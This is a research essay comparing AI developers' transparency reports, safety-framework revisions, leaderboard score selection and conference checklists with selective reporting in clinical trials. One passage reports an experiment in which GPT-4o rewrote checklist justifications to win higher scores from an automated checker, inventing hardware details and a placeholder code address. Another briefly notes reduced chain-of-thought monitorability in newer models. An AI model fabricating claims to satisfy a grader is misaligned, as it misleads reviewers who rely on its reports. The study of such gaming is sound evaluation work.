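Answering "not applicable" in a transparency report closely resembles excluding an ineligible patient from a trial's analysis. Researchers sometimes discover after randomisation that a patient was never eligible, and *Exclusion of enrolled participants in randomised controlled trials* lists this among the common reasons for exclusion. Nüesch and colleagues accept that excluding these patients may not bias the result if the decision uses only information from before randomisation, and if patients and doctors do not know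 who received which treatment. A developer is not blinded in this way, because it can find out what its answer would be before deciding whether the item applies.

### Developers who are missing altogether

Missing data affect a developer's score when an item is blank, and the industry average when a whole developer is absent. The FMTI keeps all 100 indicators in each company's denominator, much as an intention-to-treat analysis keeps every patient, but its 2025 average of about 41 leaves out the ten companies without a score. If those ten could have scored anything from 0 to 100, the average for all 23 lies between 23 and 66.

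The six companies that the team scored without their cooperation are somewhat like the traced HIV patients. These companies averaged in the mid-20s, and if the ten absent companies had scored similarly, the average for all 23 would be about 34. This is a rough guess, because the team's searches were incomplete and it chose the six for their importance. Several of the absent companies are also important, and Wan and colleagues name Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia among those that declined.

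A developer with little to report can do better by not submitting a report. A report full of blanks would place it near the bottom of the ranking, but if it submits nothing, it is left unranked unless the scorers assess it anyway. Readers can count the blanks in a published report, but they will notice a missing developer only if they think to look for it or the scorers list it.

### Why "not at random" should be the default

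A developer that leaves an item blank often knows the answer and benefits from a good score, whereas patients seldom drop out of a trial to improve its results. The developer's decision can therefore depend directly on how the answer would look. Data withheld for this reason are called "missing not at random".

Wan and colleagues suggest that copyright lawsuits discourage developers from describing their training data, and note that Anthropic settled one for $1.5 billion. A developer that used copyrighted books without permission has more to fear from disclosure than one that licensed everything. A scorer cannot correct for this difference by adjusting for company size, country and business model, the way an analyst adjusts for age.

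Data that are missing not at random do not always hide worse practice, however. Wan and colleagues observe that developers disclose the least about computing power for the models thought to have used the most. They suggest that companies may withhold this information because they see their investment in computing as a competitive advantage. An average of the disclosed figures would therefore be too low, but using a lot of computing power is not in itself bad practice.

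Each item needs its own argument about the direction of the bias. For risk tests, there is a good case that the missing results are worse than the reported ones, because bad results can lead to lawsuits. The case is weaker for technical methods and security measures.

### When secrecy hides good practice

A developer might keep an effective way of filtering dangerous material secret because competitors would copy it, or keep its defences secret because it worries that describing them would help an attacker. The missing values would then be higher than the reported ones, and the reported average would be too low. If the missing values in the example averaged 0.95 instead of 0.4, the true average would be 0.845, which is 0.045 above the reported 0.8.

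This seems to have happened with the protection of model weights. Sixteen companies had made voluntary commitments to the Biden administration that included security practices. By the end of 2024, 11 of them had published nothing about how they protected their weights, according to a count that Wan and colleagues cite. The 2025 index then prompted some companies to describe their measures for the first time. Some of these measures may have been new, but it is more likely that at least some companies had already been protecting their weights without disclosing it. If so, a reader who treated every blank as a failure would have judged those companies too harshly.

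The same episode also makes security a weaker general excuse for withholding information. Wan and colleagues argue that developers can disclose as much as this indicator requires with little or no loss of security. They note that Anthropic and Google both earned the point, though both cite security as a reason for withholding other information. This argument covers only a general description of a company's defences, and publishing a full account could still be dangerous.

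Claims of trade secrecy are harder for outsiders to assess. In 2025, IBM satisfied all 34 upstream indicators, including those on data and computing power, while Midjourney and Mistral satisfied none. Wan and colleagues interpret this range as a sign that companies choose how much to disclose and that market conditions do not prevent them from disclosing more. But IBM put the total cost of its model at $10 million, and a company that has spent far more may have more to lose by revealing its methods. A company with poor practices can also cite trade secrecy, so the claim alone does not narrow the bounds.

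## Do AI developers' disclosures show the pattern the trial evidence predicts?

AI developers' disclosures show part of the predicted pattern. Developers often revise their safety policies without saying exactly what changed, and they publish comparable results on what their models can do far more often than on the harm the models might cause. There is some evidence that the unannounced changes tend to favour the developer. But nobody has shown that the test results developers withhold are worse than the ones they publish, and the evidence on whether standards help is limited.

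| Prediction | What happened in trials | AI record so far |
|---|---|---|
| Undeclared changes are common | Most trials that COMPare checked had at least one | Supported for safety policies |
| The changes favour the reporter | Researchers more often reported significant results in full | Some support |
| Omitted results are worse than reported ones | Most of the antidepressant trials that the FDA judged unsuccessful went unpublished | Barely tested, with no clear support |
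| Harms are reported less than benefits | Danish researchers reported harms in less detail | Supported for shared tests |
| Endorsing a standard does not secure compliance | Journals that endorsed CONSORT still published switched outcomes | Weak evidence |

### Undeclared changes to safety policies

The closest thing AI companies have to a trial protocol is a safety framework, in which a developer sets out which dangerous capabilities it will test for and what it will do if a model has them. In *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) examined how openly developers revise these frameworks. Twelve developers published one after an international AI summit in Seoul in 2024. Zhu collected 43 versions, all the public ones except three that could not be retrieved, along with anything the developers had published about each revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

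Seven of the developers had issued more than one numbered or dated version. Zhu compared 12 pairs of consecutive versions and traced 710 commitments, which ranged from firm promises to statements of what the company "may" do. Each commitment either stayed the same, became stronger or weaker, disappeared, moved to another document, or was new. A change counted as material if it altered who must act, what the commitment covers, what triggers it, how binding it is, what the developer will disclose, or what follows from a test result.

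Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the developer's account of the revision would learn about each material change. There were three possible answers:

- Announced: the account identifies the change and its direction.
- Partially announced: the account mentions the commitment, or commitments of that kind, but not how they changed.
- Silent: the account does not mention the change even in general terms.

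The silent revision rate is the share of material changes that the account does not identify. If M is the number of material changes, P the number partially announced and S the number that are silent, then

strict rate = (S + P)/M  and  lenient rate = S/M

For eight of the 12 pairs, the developer gave an account of the changes. These pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 140 were announced, 134 partially announced and 118 silent. The share of unannounced changes is 64% under the strict measure, which counts partial announcements as unannounced, and 30% under the lenient one, which does not. The difference comes from vague summaries, such as a changelog note that safeguard requirements are now less prescriptive, with no list of which ones.

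Google DeepMind, for instance, had set one threshold in its safety framework at AI that substantially speeds up research and development, and gave a doubling of the 2020–2024 rate as an example. In the next version, the company refers only to "historical rates", although it announced that it had "sharpened" its capability levels. OpenAI had promised in its own framework to "continue to enable external research and government access". In the next version, it kept only an optional clause on outside evaluation, and it did not list the change among the 12 items in its changelog.

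The 64% excludes the developers' best and worst disclosure practices. xAI published no account of its four revisions, which contained 88 material changes. Counting those changes as silent would raise the strict rate to 71% and the lenient rate to 43%. Anthropic, by contrast, published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its revisions. Zhu traced one in full and found that the markings covered all five of its material changes. If each section of a framework counts as one unit, the strict and lenient rates fall to 49% and 20%.

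Developers replaced nine files with altered text under the same label or web address, without a new version number. Two of these replacements were material.

Developers clearly announced 38% of the commitments they added, while trial authors in COMPare declared 13.7% of the outcomes they added. Policy commitments and trial outcomes are so different that it is hard to say whether the problem is worse in AI than in medicine.

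### Are developers quieter about weakening a commitment?

Of 306 changes to existing commitments across all 12 pairs, 230 (75%) weakened a commitment, removed it or moved it to another document. Zhu counted changes that both strengthened and weakened a commitment as weakenings, and without those mixed cases the share is 70%. Developers also added 173 commitments, which both figures exclude. If these are included, weakenings, removals and relocations make up 48% of material changes.

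Developers also announced the loosening less often:

| Type of change | Number in the eight pairs with an account | Silent on the strict reading |
|---|---|---|
| Weakened, removed or moved elsewhere | 187 | 70% |
| Added | 151 | 62% |
| Strengthened | 54 | 52% |

The gap between 70% and 52% is statistically significant if every change counts as a separate observation. But one person may write an entire changelog, so changes within a revision are not fully independent. Comparing weakenings with strengthenings within each revision avoids much of this problem. Weakenings were more often silent in seven of the eight revisions, by 2 to 80 percentage points. If direction made no difference, this would happen in seven or more of the eight revisions about 3.5% of the time. Zhu does not infer that anyone meant to hide anything, since changelog writers may simply be enthusiastic about the new measures.

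The coding is the study's main weakness. Claude, Anthropic's family of language models, helped code all 710 commitments, and Anthropic's frameworks account for 165 of the 392 changes behind the main result. Zhu, who held the hypothesis, also wrote the coding rules and settled the disputed cases, and no other person coded the data independently.

Two other Claude models recoded a sample of 50 commitments. They agreed well with Zhu on which changes were material, but they scored only 0.59 and 0.60 on Krippendorff's alpha for whether changes were announced, partially announced or silent. Alpha measures agreement, with 1 being perfect and 0 being what chance would produce. The usual minimum for even a tentative conclusion is 0.667.

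Most of the disagreements were over whether an account had announced a change fully or only partially, which affects the strict rate but not the lenient one. In this sample, the two models' strict rates were 52% and 55%, compared with 58% under Zhu's codes. The strict rate of 64% may therefore be a few points too high, while the lenient rate of 30% looks more reliable. These checks would not detect a mistake shared by all the Claude models or built into the coding rules.

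### Choosing the best score

Developers can also favour themselves by testing several versions of a model and publishing only one result. Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) studied this in *The Leaderboard Illusion*, using Chatbot Arena, a website now called Arena. Visitors enter a prompt, see answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a score much like a chess rating, in which beating a strong opponent counts for more.

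Arena let developers test unreleased models under false names and did not require them to publish the scores. Singh and colleagues identified 27 such models from Meta in the months before it released Llama 4 in 2025, and ten from Google. They could not see the private scores, so they could not show that any developer had withheld a low one. They measured how much a developer could gain by choosing which scores to publish. They submitted two identical copies of one model, which scored 1052 and 1069, with four competing models ranked between them. Two slightly different versions of a larger model scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

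Arena replied, correctly, that the scores of the identical copies were within each other's margins of error. But those margins are the reason a developer gains by picking the best score. If a developer submitted 27 identical copies and each score had a margin of about 20 points either way, the earlier formula for the best of several results implies that the top score would be about 20 points too high. Arena itself estimated the gain at around 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes, and said it would shrink towards zero as new votes came in. These estimates are compatible, because more votes mean smaller margins.

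The much larger gains in *The Leaderboard Illusion* come from a simulation and deserve less weight. Singh and colleagues put the gain at about 100 points from 10 variants in one place and about 50 points from 20 variants in another. Arena objected that the simulated gain depends on how much the researchers assume the variants differ. The researchers also have a stake in the dispute, since several work for Cohere, whose models compete on the leaderboard.

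The Llama 4 release provides a more direct example of a flattering result. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a review of forecasting research, reports that the Maverick model Meta submitted for evaluation was tuned for conversation and differed substantially from the version it released. The Decoder, a technology news site, reported that the ordinary Maverick did significantly worse when Meta submitted it.

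Arena has since changed some of its rules, which it sets out in *Live and Community-Driven AI Model Evaluation*. If a developer tested a model privately before release, Arena now marks its score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. These new votes remove most of the effect of chance on a score that was high by luck in private testing. Developers who offer early access to a model on the site must confirm in writing that it is identical to the one they will release, and Arena removes the model if it differs. Nobody can stop a public model's test once it has begun.

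Arena did not adopt the researchers' main proposal, to publish every score. A developer may still test many variants privately and withdraw any of them, so it can pick the one Arena's voters like best. If it releases that variant, though, the score accurately reflects what those voters prefer.

Away from leaderboards, developers can run a test in whatever way suits their model. The forecasting review cites research in which developers often used non-standard prompts and outside evaluators often obtained substantially lower scores. Readers can seldom check a developer's score against another source. *Evaluation Cards* (Reuel, Chim and colleagues, 2026) found that 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark (a standard test) in a large public collection have results from only one source. Where several organisations had reported the same measurement, their results differed by more than 5% in 94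 of 181 cases. Such a difference does not by itself show that the developer's figure was higher.

### Do companies score themselves generously?

In the 2025 FMTI, the seven companies that wrote their own reports averaged about 54 points, and the six whose reports the index team wrote averaged about 25. These averages are estimates from the published group averages and scores. Wan and colleagues attribute the gap largely to effort. The gap could also arise because more open companies are more willing to take part, or because companies describe themselves generously.

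The gap between companies that wrote their own reports and those that did not comes almost entirely from the top and bottom of the ranking. The top three, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, wrote their own reports and averaged 78. The bottom three, Midjourney, Mistral and xAI, left the work to the index team and averaged 15. Among the seven companies in the middle, the four that wrote their own reports (Amazon, Google, Meta and OpenAI) averaged about 36, and the three that did not (Alibaba, Anthropic and DeepSeek) averaged about 35. If writing a report usually earned a company many extra points, a gap should appear in the middle too.

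Changes in scores over time also don't closely track who wrote the reports. Anthropic and Mistral wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, and their scores fell by 5 and 37 points respectively. Meta wrote its own in both years, and its score fell by 29 points. The stricter indicators may explain some of these falls.

With so few companies, this is only suggestive, but it is more consistent with companies differing in openness than with companies generally describing themselves too generously. Effort probably matters too, particularly for companies that were already willing to disclose a lot. An individual company could still have overstated its practices without the index team noticing.

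### Are the missing results worse?

Testing this prediction requires the results that developers left out. For public benchmarks, outsiders can sometimes get these results by running the tests on a released model.

*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) used benchmark results to look for selective reporting. The researchers combined many benchmarks into an estimate of each model's general ability. They compared estimates from benchmarks on which leading developers had published results with estimates from the other benchmarks. If developers chose flattering benchmarks, their models should look more capable on the benchmarks they reported. To see how large a difference could arise by chance, the researchers split the benchmarks at random. They found no statistically significant evidence that developers reported results strategically or trained their models to do well on particular benchmarks.

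This counts against the prediction, but the test could easily miss selective reporting. A benchmark counted as reported if any leading developer had published even one result on it. If OpenAI, say, withheld a poor score on a benchmark that Google had reported, the test would not detect it. The benchmarks also measure capabilities, so the test cannot show whether developers withhold bad safety results.

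Developers sometimes leave out a result because the test has become too easy. *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) notes that GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 were released without scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, or MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems. The best models now do so well on these tests that the scores hardly distinguish them, so it would be a mistake to treat the missing scores as failures.

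Developers sometimes disclose unfavorable results too. Many models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers monitor this "chain of thought" for signs of harmful plans. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, it disclosed "a substantial decrease in chain-of-thought monitorability". *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026) says that Anthropic and Google DeepMind have reported similar difficulties with their newest models. None of the three companies reports all five measures that Davies and Bearman recommend, so they may still be selective about which problems they quantify. But OpenAI's disclosure drew considerable criticism, and OpenAI would not have made it if it published only flattering results.

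### Capabilities and harms

The prediction that harms get less coverage than benefits has better support. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), an annual survey of the field, lists which benchmark results developers had published for seven leading models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. The list covers nine capability benchmarks and nine responsible-AI benchmarks, the latter covering areas such as bias, factual accuracy and resistance to misuse. Developers had published 36 of the 63 possible capability results but only five of the 63 possible responsible-AI results, three of them for Claude Opus 4.5.

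Disclosures about AI agents, systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, show a similar imbalance. For *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) looked for 45 pieces of information on each of 30 agents. They found nothing public for 135 of the 240 safety entries (56%) and for 227 of all 1,350 entries, which implies that only about 8% of the other entries were blank. Developers had published no internal safety results for 25 of the agents and no outside test results for 23, according to the University of Cambridge's *Most AI bots lack basic safety disclosures, study finds*.

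Some of those blanks exist because Staufer and colleagues counted only information about the agent itself, not about the language model inside it. A company that builds an agent on Claude and relies on Anthropic's safety tests would have a blank, although those tests reduce some of the uncertainty. The choice is still reasonable, because an agent's tools and permissions can create dangers that tests of the model alone would miss.

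Most large developers publish some safety results. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that sell access to their own models and found numerical safety results from seven of them. Six had compared the safety of successive versions, and xAI had corrected an error in its earlier reporting. This makes it hard to argue that developers simply ignore harms.

These findings are compatible with the AI Index because developers mostly publish results from safety tests they chose themselves. Stanford HAI points out that developers test their models internally but rarely report results on shared benchmarks. A reader can therefore learn that a company's new model refused more harmful requests than its old one, but not whether it is safer than a competitor's. The vague reporting of harms in the Danish trials caused a milder version of the same problem.

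Outsiders supply some of the safety results that developers don't report. In Reuel and colleagues' collection, the developer was the only source for 15.1% of the results on agent benchmarks but 0.8% of those on safety benchmarks. Readers can often find comparable safety results, though usually from someone other than the developer.

Release notes also tend to leave out safety. Eight of the nine companies in *Silent Updates* publish them, and the notes cover new models and prices fairly well, but only two companies flag changes that matter for safety.

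### Do standards improve disclosure?

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, in effect since 1 January 2026, requires large developers to publish any materially modified safety framework within 30 days, along with a justification for the change. In Zhu's data, the strict silent revision rate was 60% for the three revisions before that date and 67% for the five after it. Eight revisions are too few to show that the law had no effect.

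The silence also does not show that developers broke the law. CONSORT requires trial authors to declare each change, but the California law requires developers only to explain why a framework changed, so they can comply while leaving most of the changes unmentioned. The European Union's voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI goes somewhat further and requires signatories to provide a changelog that states how and why the framework changed, though a general summary may satisfy that too.

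Wan and colleagues report that companies that signed the European code scored only slightly higher on the 2025 FMTI than those that did not. Most of the difference came from the indicators on how people use models and on the developer's policies. The signatories may have been a little more open before they signed, so the code's effect could be even smaller. But the comparison is a poor test of compliance, because many FMTI indicators cover information that the code does not require companies to make public.

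Anthropic's record shows that a developer can accept a standard and still leave readers unable to check whether it complies. In its compliance framework, Anthropic promises a changelog with justifications, and the changelog describes four versions. But the company has withdrawn the three earlier versions, so outsiders cannot check the changelog against them.

### Where the comparison with trials breaks down

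A trial protocol fixes how researchers will measure an effect, whereas developers are supposed to revise a safety framework as they learn more. Some of the weakened rules may be sensible corrections of ones that did not work. A developer would come closest to outcome switching if it loosened a threshold after discovering that its new model had crossed it. Comparing the published texts, as Zhu did, cannot show whether that has happened.

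The tests themselves usually have no public plan. Reuel and colleagues' records include a field for a link to a pre-registered plan, and it is empty for all 635 benchmarks in their collection. Without a plan, nobody can tell whether a developer left out a result or never intended to run the test.

Leaving out a disappointing result makes a medical treatment look better, but a developer that leaves one out usually loses a point on the FMTI. The trial evidence therefore applies best to leaderboards and to indexes in which experts judge a company's practices from what it publishes. On a disclosure index, a developer gains more from a generous description or a questionable non-applicability claim than from disclosing nothing.

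The most important difference is that no AI regulator has a complete record of developers' test results to compare disclosures with, like the FDA files that Turner and colleagues used. The EU's AI Office receives each revised framework from the companies that signed the code, so it could calculate silent revision rates, but the frameworks contain promises rather than test results.

Rerunning a developer's tests is only a partial substitute. Outsiders cannot test versions a developer never released, and they often cannot be sure they are testing the model a safety report describes. OpenAI's safety report on GPT-5, for example, does not say which of the dated versions on sale it covers. DeepSeek used the same model name for 19 months while the model behind it went through ten documented releases. Abraham and Bucknall found that none of the nine companies lets an outsider confirm that the model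 it serves is the one it evaluated. Six of the nine also have terms of service that restrict benchmarking or could plausibly be read that way.

### How often are "not applicable" claims false?

No study has measured how often AI developers falsely claim that an item does not apply to them. To measure this, researchers would need access to the companies' internal records, and they cannot infer the rate from the evidence from employers, doctors and schools.

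Two of the newer indexes avoid the problem by not letting developers decide which items apply to them. In the AI Agent Index, the researchers choose between "not applicable", "none" for something they have confirmed is absent, and "none found" for something they could not find. They gave every company four weeks to correct the entries, but only 23% replied at all, and the researchers received substantive comments on only four of the 30 agents.

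The scorecard in *Silent Updates* shows that excluding questions as not applicable can change a ranking even when the developer has no part in the decision. Two of its questions, worth one point each, ask whether a company's chatbot and its service for software developers use the same model. Abraham and Bucknall excluded these questions for companies without a comparable chatbot. Cohere was one of them, so its maximum fell from 37 points to 35. OpenAI earned 23 of 37 points, or 62.2%, and Cohere earned 22 of 35, or 62.9%. OpenAI therefore ranks first by points and Cohere by percentage. If Cohere had a comparable chatbot and failed both questions, it would score 59.5%.

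## Does requiring a justification prevent false exemptions?

Requiring developers to justify each "not applicable" answer would probably catch some careless mistakes, but there is little evidence that it prevents false claims. The closest evidence comes from AI research conferences, where authors fill in a checklist about their own papers. When they are supposed to give a reason, many write a few words or nothing. In one experiment, an AI model earned higher marks by inventing details. A justification is more useful if it includes a specific claim that a reader could disprove.

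### Two checklists

The Conference on Neural Information Processing Systems (NeurIPS), one of the largest machine-learning conferences, requires a checklist with every submitted paper. Authors answer "Yes", "No" or "N/A" to questions such as whether they discuss the limitations of their work and share their code. The 2026 instructions call for a justification of one or two sentences after every answer, including "N/A". Reviewers see the checklist, and the conference publishes the final version with each accepted paper.

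According to the instructions, "N/A" can mean either that the question is not applicable or that the information is not available. A paper without experiments needs no error bars, but if the authors ran experiments and lost the data needed to calculate error bars, the paper has a gap. If a scorer excluded both cases from the denominator, losing the data could raise the paper's score.

The guidelines for individual questions are more precise. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) reprints the 2024 version. For the question about proofs, "N/A" means that the paper has no theoretical results, which a reader can check in minutes. For the question about limitations, it means that the paper has no limitations, which few authors could honestly claim. For the question about the conference's code of ethics, it means that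 the authors have not reviewed the code, so authors who choose it are admitting neglect.

The Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL), the main society for research on language technology, has a similar checklist with a looser rule. ACL Rolling Review, which organises peer review for the society's conferences, tells authors who answer "Yes" to name the relevant section of the paper. Those who answer "No" must give a reason or supply the missing information. Those who answer "N/A" don't have to add anything. An author who has not thought about a project's risks can therefore avoid giving a reason by answering "N/A" instead of "No".

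### How authors filled in the ACL checklist

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected the checklists of 3,214 papers accepted at EMNLP 2025, one of the ACL's main conferences. Each checklist has 23 questions, for a total of 73,922 answers. Authors answered "N/A" to 30.9% of the questions in the main track and 32.4% in Findings, a track for papers with narrower contributions. They did not have to give a reason for any of these roughly 23,300 answers.

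Most "N/A" answers may be correct. Authors who recruited no people can properly answer "N/A" to all five questions about the treatment of participants, but every author has to answer the question on potential risks. Jinnath and Zhao report that 53% of main-track authors dismissed the risks of their work, but they count only 223 explanations for a "No" on this question among 1,809 papers (12%). If the 53% covers everyone who did not answer "Yes", about 41% chose "N/A". Authors may have preferred "N/A" because it needs no explanation, although some papers carry no risk worth discussing.

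Many authors who had to explain a "No" gave little or no explanation. Of 2,074 such cases in the main track, 213 had no explanation and 721 had one of ten words or fewer, together about 45%. On the question about risks, 17.1% of the explanations were blank. ACL Rolling Review can reject a paper without review if its authors systematically fail to give sections or reasons, but all of these papers were reviewed and accepted.

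However, the length of a justification is a poor measure of its quality. Goldberg and colleagues print an example in which authors answered "N/A" to the question about proofs and explained, "There is no theory in this paper." That seven-word explanation is sufficient, and anyone can check it. Jinnath and Zhao count as adequate a more doubtful explanation, that licensing does not apply because the authors neither release nor use datasets or models. The sample covers only authors who had said that they used or created research materials such as code, datasets or models. The explanation could be true if they used only code, but code has licences too. The minimum word count that Jinnath and Zhao recommend could have excluded the good explanation and allowed the doubtful one.

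Some checklists contain contradictory answers. In 281 main-track papers (15.5%), authors answered "No" to a general question, such as whether they had used or created research materials, and then "Yes" to a follow-up, such as whether they had documented those materials. The study's abstract gives a lower figure of 6% for all checklists. A "No" to the general question excuses authors from the follow-ups, so many of these authors had probably claimed a false exemption. They answered the follow-ups anyway and so gained nothing from the exemption, which makes carelessness the most likely explanation.

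Jinnath and Zhao suggest that the form block the follow-up questions after a "No". This would remove the contradictions, but also the evidence that the "No" was wrong. It would be safer to warn authors when their two answers conflict and ask them to correct one.

EMNLP 2025 published each accepted paper's checklist as an appendix. In ACL Rolling Review's *EMNLP 2025 to include Responsible NLP Checklists as Paper Appendices* (2025), the organisers hoped that authors would think more carefully if they knew others would read their answers. The results are disappointing, but they are not a fair test of whether publishing the answers makes authors more careful. The notice appeared in June 2025 and addressed authors who were about to commit their papers to the conference. Authors fill in the checklist earlier, when they submit a paper for review, so some had probably answered before they knew that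 EMNLP would publish their answers.

### Do the answers match the papers?

Jinnath and Zhao did not test whether the answers were true. They linked authors' references to sections of the papers, but left it to later research to check whether those sections answer the questions. They noticed that some authors who said they had discussed risks pointed to a passage that covered only technical shortcomings. Checking would sometimes be slow, because one checklist had more than 40 references to fewer than five sections.

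Older checklists give some idea of how often answers are wrong. Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed 10,405 submissions to four conferences in 2020 and 2021. Acceptance rates rose with the number of "Yes" answers, but papers with "Yes" to every question had a lower rate than this trend predicts. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of those authors ticked every box to get through the form. They also cite a check at NeurIPS 2019, where 38.8% of submissions claimed to provide code but reviewers could confirm it for only 27.7% of all submissions. More than a quarter of the claims went unconfirmed, though reviewers may have overlooked some of the code.

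The "not applicable" answers from NeurIPS 2019 also look too frequent. Researchers answered that error bars did not apply to their results for 36% of submissions, and that they had described how they ran their experiments for 89%. At least a quarter of all submissions must therefore have had both answers. Some of these "not applicable" answers were right, because a method that gives the same result every time has no variation to report, but this is unlikely to be true of so many submissions. Explanations were optional that year. No conference seems to have tested the effect of requiring them, which it could do by randomly assigning researchers to forms with or without the requirement.

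A false checklist answer gains an author little. Magnusson and colleagues infer from the poor results of papers with all-"Yes" checklists that reviewers judged the papers, not the checklists. An AI developer has more to gain, because it can earn a point on an index such as the FMTI for the answer itself.

### Inventing reasons for an automated checker

A scorer with hundreds of justifications to read may want to use a language model. Goldberg and colleagues built such an assistant on OpenAI's GPT-4 and offered it to authors before the NeurIPS 2024 deadline. Authors submitted 234 papers to the assistant. For each question, they received feedback on whether their answer needed improvement, based on the answer, its justification and the paper.

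The assistant may have corrected some mistaken exemptions. Authors submitted 40 of the papers twice. Five changed their answer from "N/A" to "Yes" on the question about documenting new datasets, code or models, and three did so on the question about effects on society. Goldberg and colleagues had no comparison group, so the submitting authors might have made these changes without the assistant. The assistant also made mistakes. Of the 52 authors who described problems with it, 20 complained of inaccuracy and 14 said it was too strict.

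The researchers then tested whether authors could get higher scores from the assistant without changing their papers. They gave a second model, GPT-4o, the original reasons and the assistant's feedback, and allowed it three attempts at rewriting each reason. Average scores rose on 14 of the 15 questions. The researchers rescored the best versions several times before comparing them with the originals, so a single lucky score does not explain the gain.

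Some of the rewritten reasons were false. GPT-4o described computer hardware that appeared in neither the paper nor the authors' own answer, and gave a placeholder web address as the location of the code. The assistant accepted both, although it had the text of the paper and could have detected that the hardware wasn't in it. The much stronger models available in 2026 would probably catch more of these fabrications, but they can also write more plausible ones. No model can determine from a developer's report alone whether a contractor hired people to label data.

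### Exclusions that an auditor reads

Under ISO/IEC 42001, an international standard for managing AI within an organisation, companies hire auditors, who review their reasons for excluding safeguards before certifying that they meet the standard. The standard's Annex A lists 38 controls, or safeguards, such as assessing how an AI system could affect people. A company need not adopt all of them, but it must write a Statement of Applicability that identifies the controls it needs and justifies what it includes and excludes. It can exclude a control because, for instance, its own risk assessment shows no need for it, or because no law or other outside rule requires it.

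The auditor sees every exclusion and can ask for the risk assessment behind it. This improves on the ACL checklist, where an author can claim an exemption without giving a reason. But the company writes the risk assessment itself, so an auditor who accepts it uncritically will accept the exclusions too.

The standard does not require companies to publish the statement. According to its web page, SAP's *ISO 42001 Statement of Applicability* outlines the controls the company has implemented and compares them with Annex A. The short description does not mention exclusions or the reasons for them. A customer could work out from a full list of adopted controls which ones a company left out, but would need the reasons to judge whether leaving them out was justified. It is unclear how many certified AI companies publish the list or the reasons.

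### Comply or explain

Corporate governance has relied on justifications for longer. Britain in the 1990s, and later the European Union, let companies listed on a stock exchange depart from a code of good practice if they explained why. The code might say that the same person should not be both chair and chief executive. Investors then decide whether the explanation is good enough.

A 2009 study for the European Commission, led by the consultancy RiskMetrics, found that companies gave insufficient explanations in more than 60% of the cases where they departed from a corporate governance code. Some stated only that they had departed from it, and others gave general reasons that would fit almost any company. Shareholders in those companies can vote against the directors, but readers of an AI index have no comparable power. There is therefore little reason to expect better explanations from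 AI developers unless the scorer can withhold the point when an explanation is poor.

### A reason for a change is not a list of changes

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) also relies on reasons, requiring large developers to justify material changes to their safety frameworks. Zhu argues that a justification is the wrong document to require because it explains why a framework changed, while only a full list shows what changed. A developer could truthfully write that it made its framework more flexible because the science had advanced, without telling readers which promises it had dropped.

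In the largest revision of its safety framework, Anthropic replaced version 2.2 with version 3.0 and explained at length why it was loosening commitments it had made regardless of what competitors did. Zhu counted 86 material changes, 58 of which Anthropic did not mention or only partly identified in its explanation. One of the unmentioned changes removed a promise to maintain a list of capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. Anthropic's reasons may have been sound, but a reader could not have used them to find that change.

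Longer explanations do not seem to help much. Zhu ranked eight revisions by how much the developers' accounts left out. The length of the account was only weakly correlated with this ranking (−0.24, where −1 would mean that longer accounts always left out less). The number of separate changes the developer listed was more strongly correlated with it (−0.58). Eight revisions are too few for precise estimates, but it is unsurprising that accounts listing fewer changes tended to leave out more. Microsoft, for example, listed six items for a revision with 21 material changes and did not fully identify 18 of those changes.

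Zhu proposes requiring developers to list every material change and say whether it strengthens or weakens the commitment. A marked-up copy of the text provides most of this information. In the Anthropic revision that Zhu traced in full, the company's markings covered five material changes, but its written summaries did not identify two of them. However, a marked-up copy also shows every trivial edit, so a developer could leave readers to find the important changes among hundreds.

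A scorer who asks only for reasons may receive good explanations for three exemptions and overlook seventeen others, so the developer should list every item that it declares inapplicable. This requirement would still need enforcement, since in the trials that COMPare checked, authors declared only 13.7% of the outcomes they had added.

SB 53 has a better rule for redactions. Developers may remove information from published documents only to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they can without revealing it, and keep the full text for five years. Readers can see that something is missing, and an investigator can later compare the stated reason with the full text. However, "trade secrets" is a broad ground, and the public cannot check whether it applies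 without seeing what the developer removed.

### Reasons that could turn out to be false

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) specifies in more detail what a good reason contains. It proposes a standard for reporting tests of whether an AI model could help someone cause harm with chemical or biological agents. The standard has 28 criteria, each worth one point, half a point or nothing.

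Several criteria concern comparisons with people. A score of 60% on a biology test means little unless the reader knows how well experts do. A developer that has no such comparison must explain why. McCaslin and colleagues expect most valid explanations to be either that the comparison was infeasible because of cost, the law or safety, or that it was uninformative, for instance because weaker models already score far above experts.

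For full credit, the developer must add supporting details, such as a rough cost estimate. In one sample answer, a developer says that export controls would have forced it to wait six to twelve months for approval. A lawyer could check that claim, unlike a bare statement that a comparison was impractical. A developer claiming the exemption must also offer another way to interpret the result.

A separate criterion requires the developer to state which results would have changed its conclusion about risk, for example by putting the model in a higher risk category. For full credit, the developer must also say whether it registered this interpretation before testing, either publicly or with a credible third party. A dated public statement would let anyone confirm that it did.

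A developer can answer "no" and still earn full credit, because the standard measures how well developers report. Unless it has to register a threshold in advance, a developer could look at its results and then name a threshold just above them. The statement would satisfy the criterion even though the results could not have contradicted the conclusion.

STREAM also leaves some exemptions to the developer. Some criteria count only "when applicable", and McCaslin and colleagues acknowledge that outsiders will often be unable to tell when a developer has wrongly ignored one, so the grade may not fall. If the developer states the exemption, readers can at least question it.

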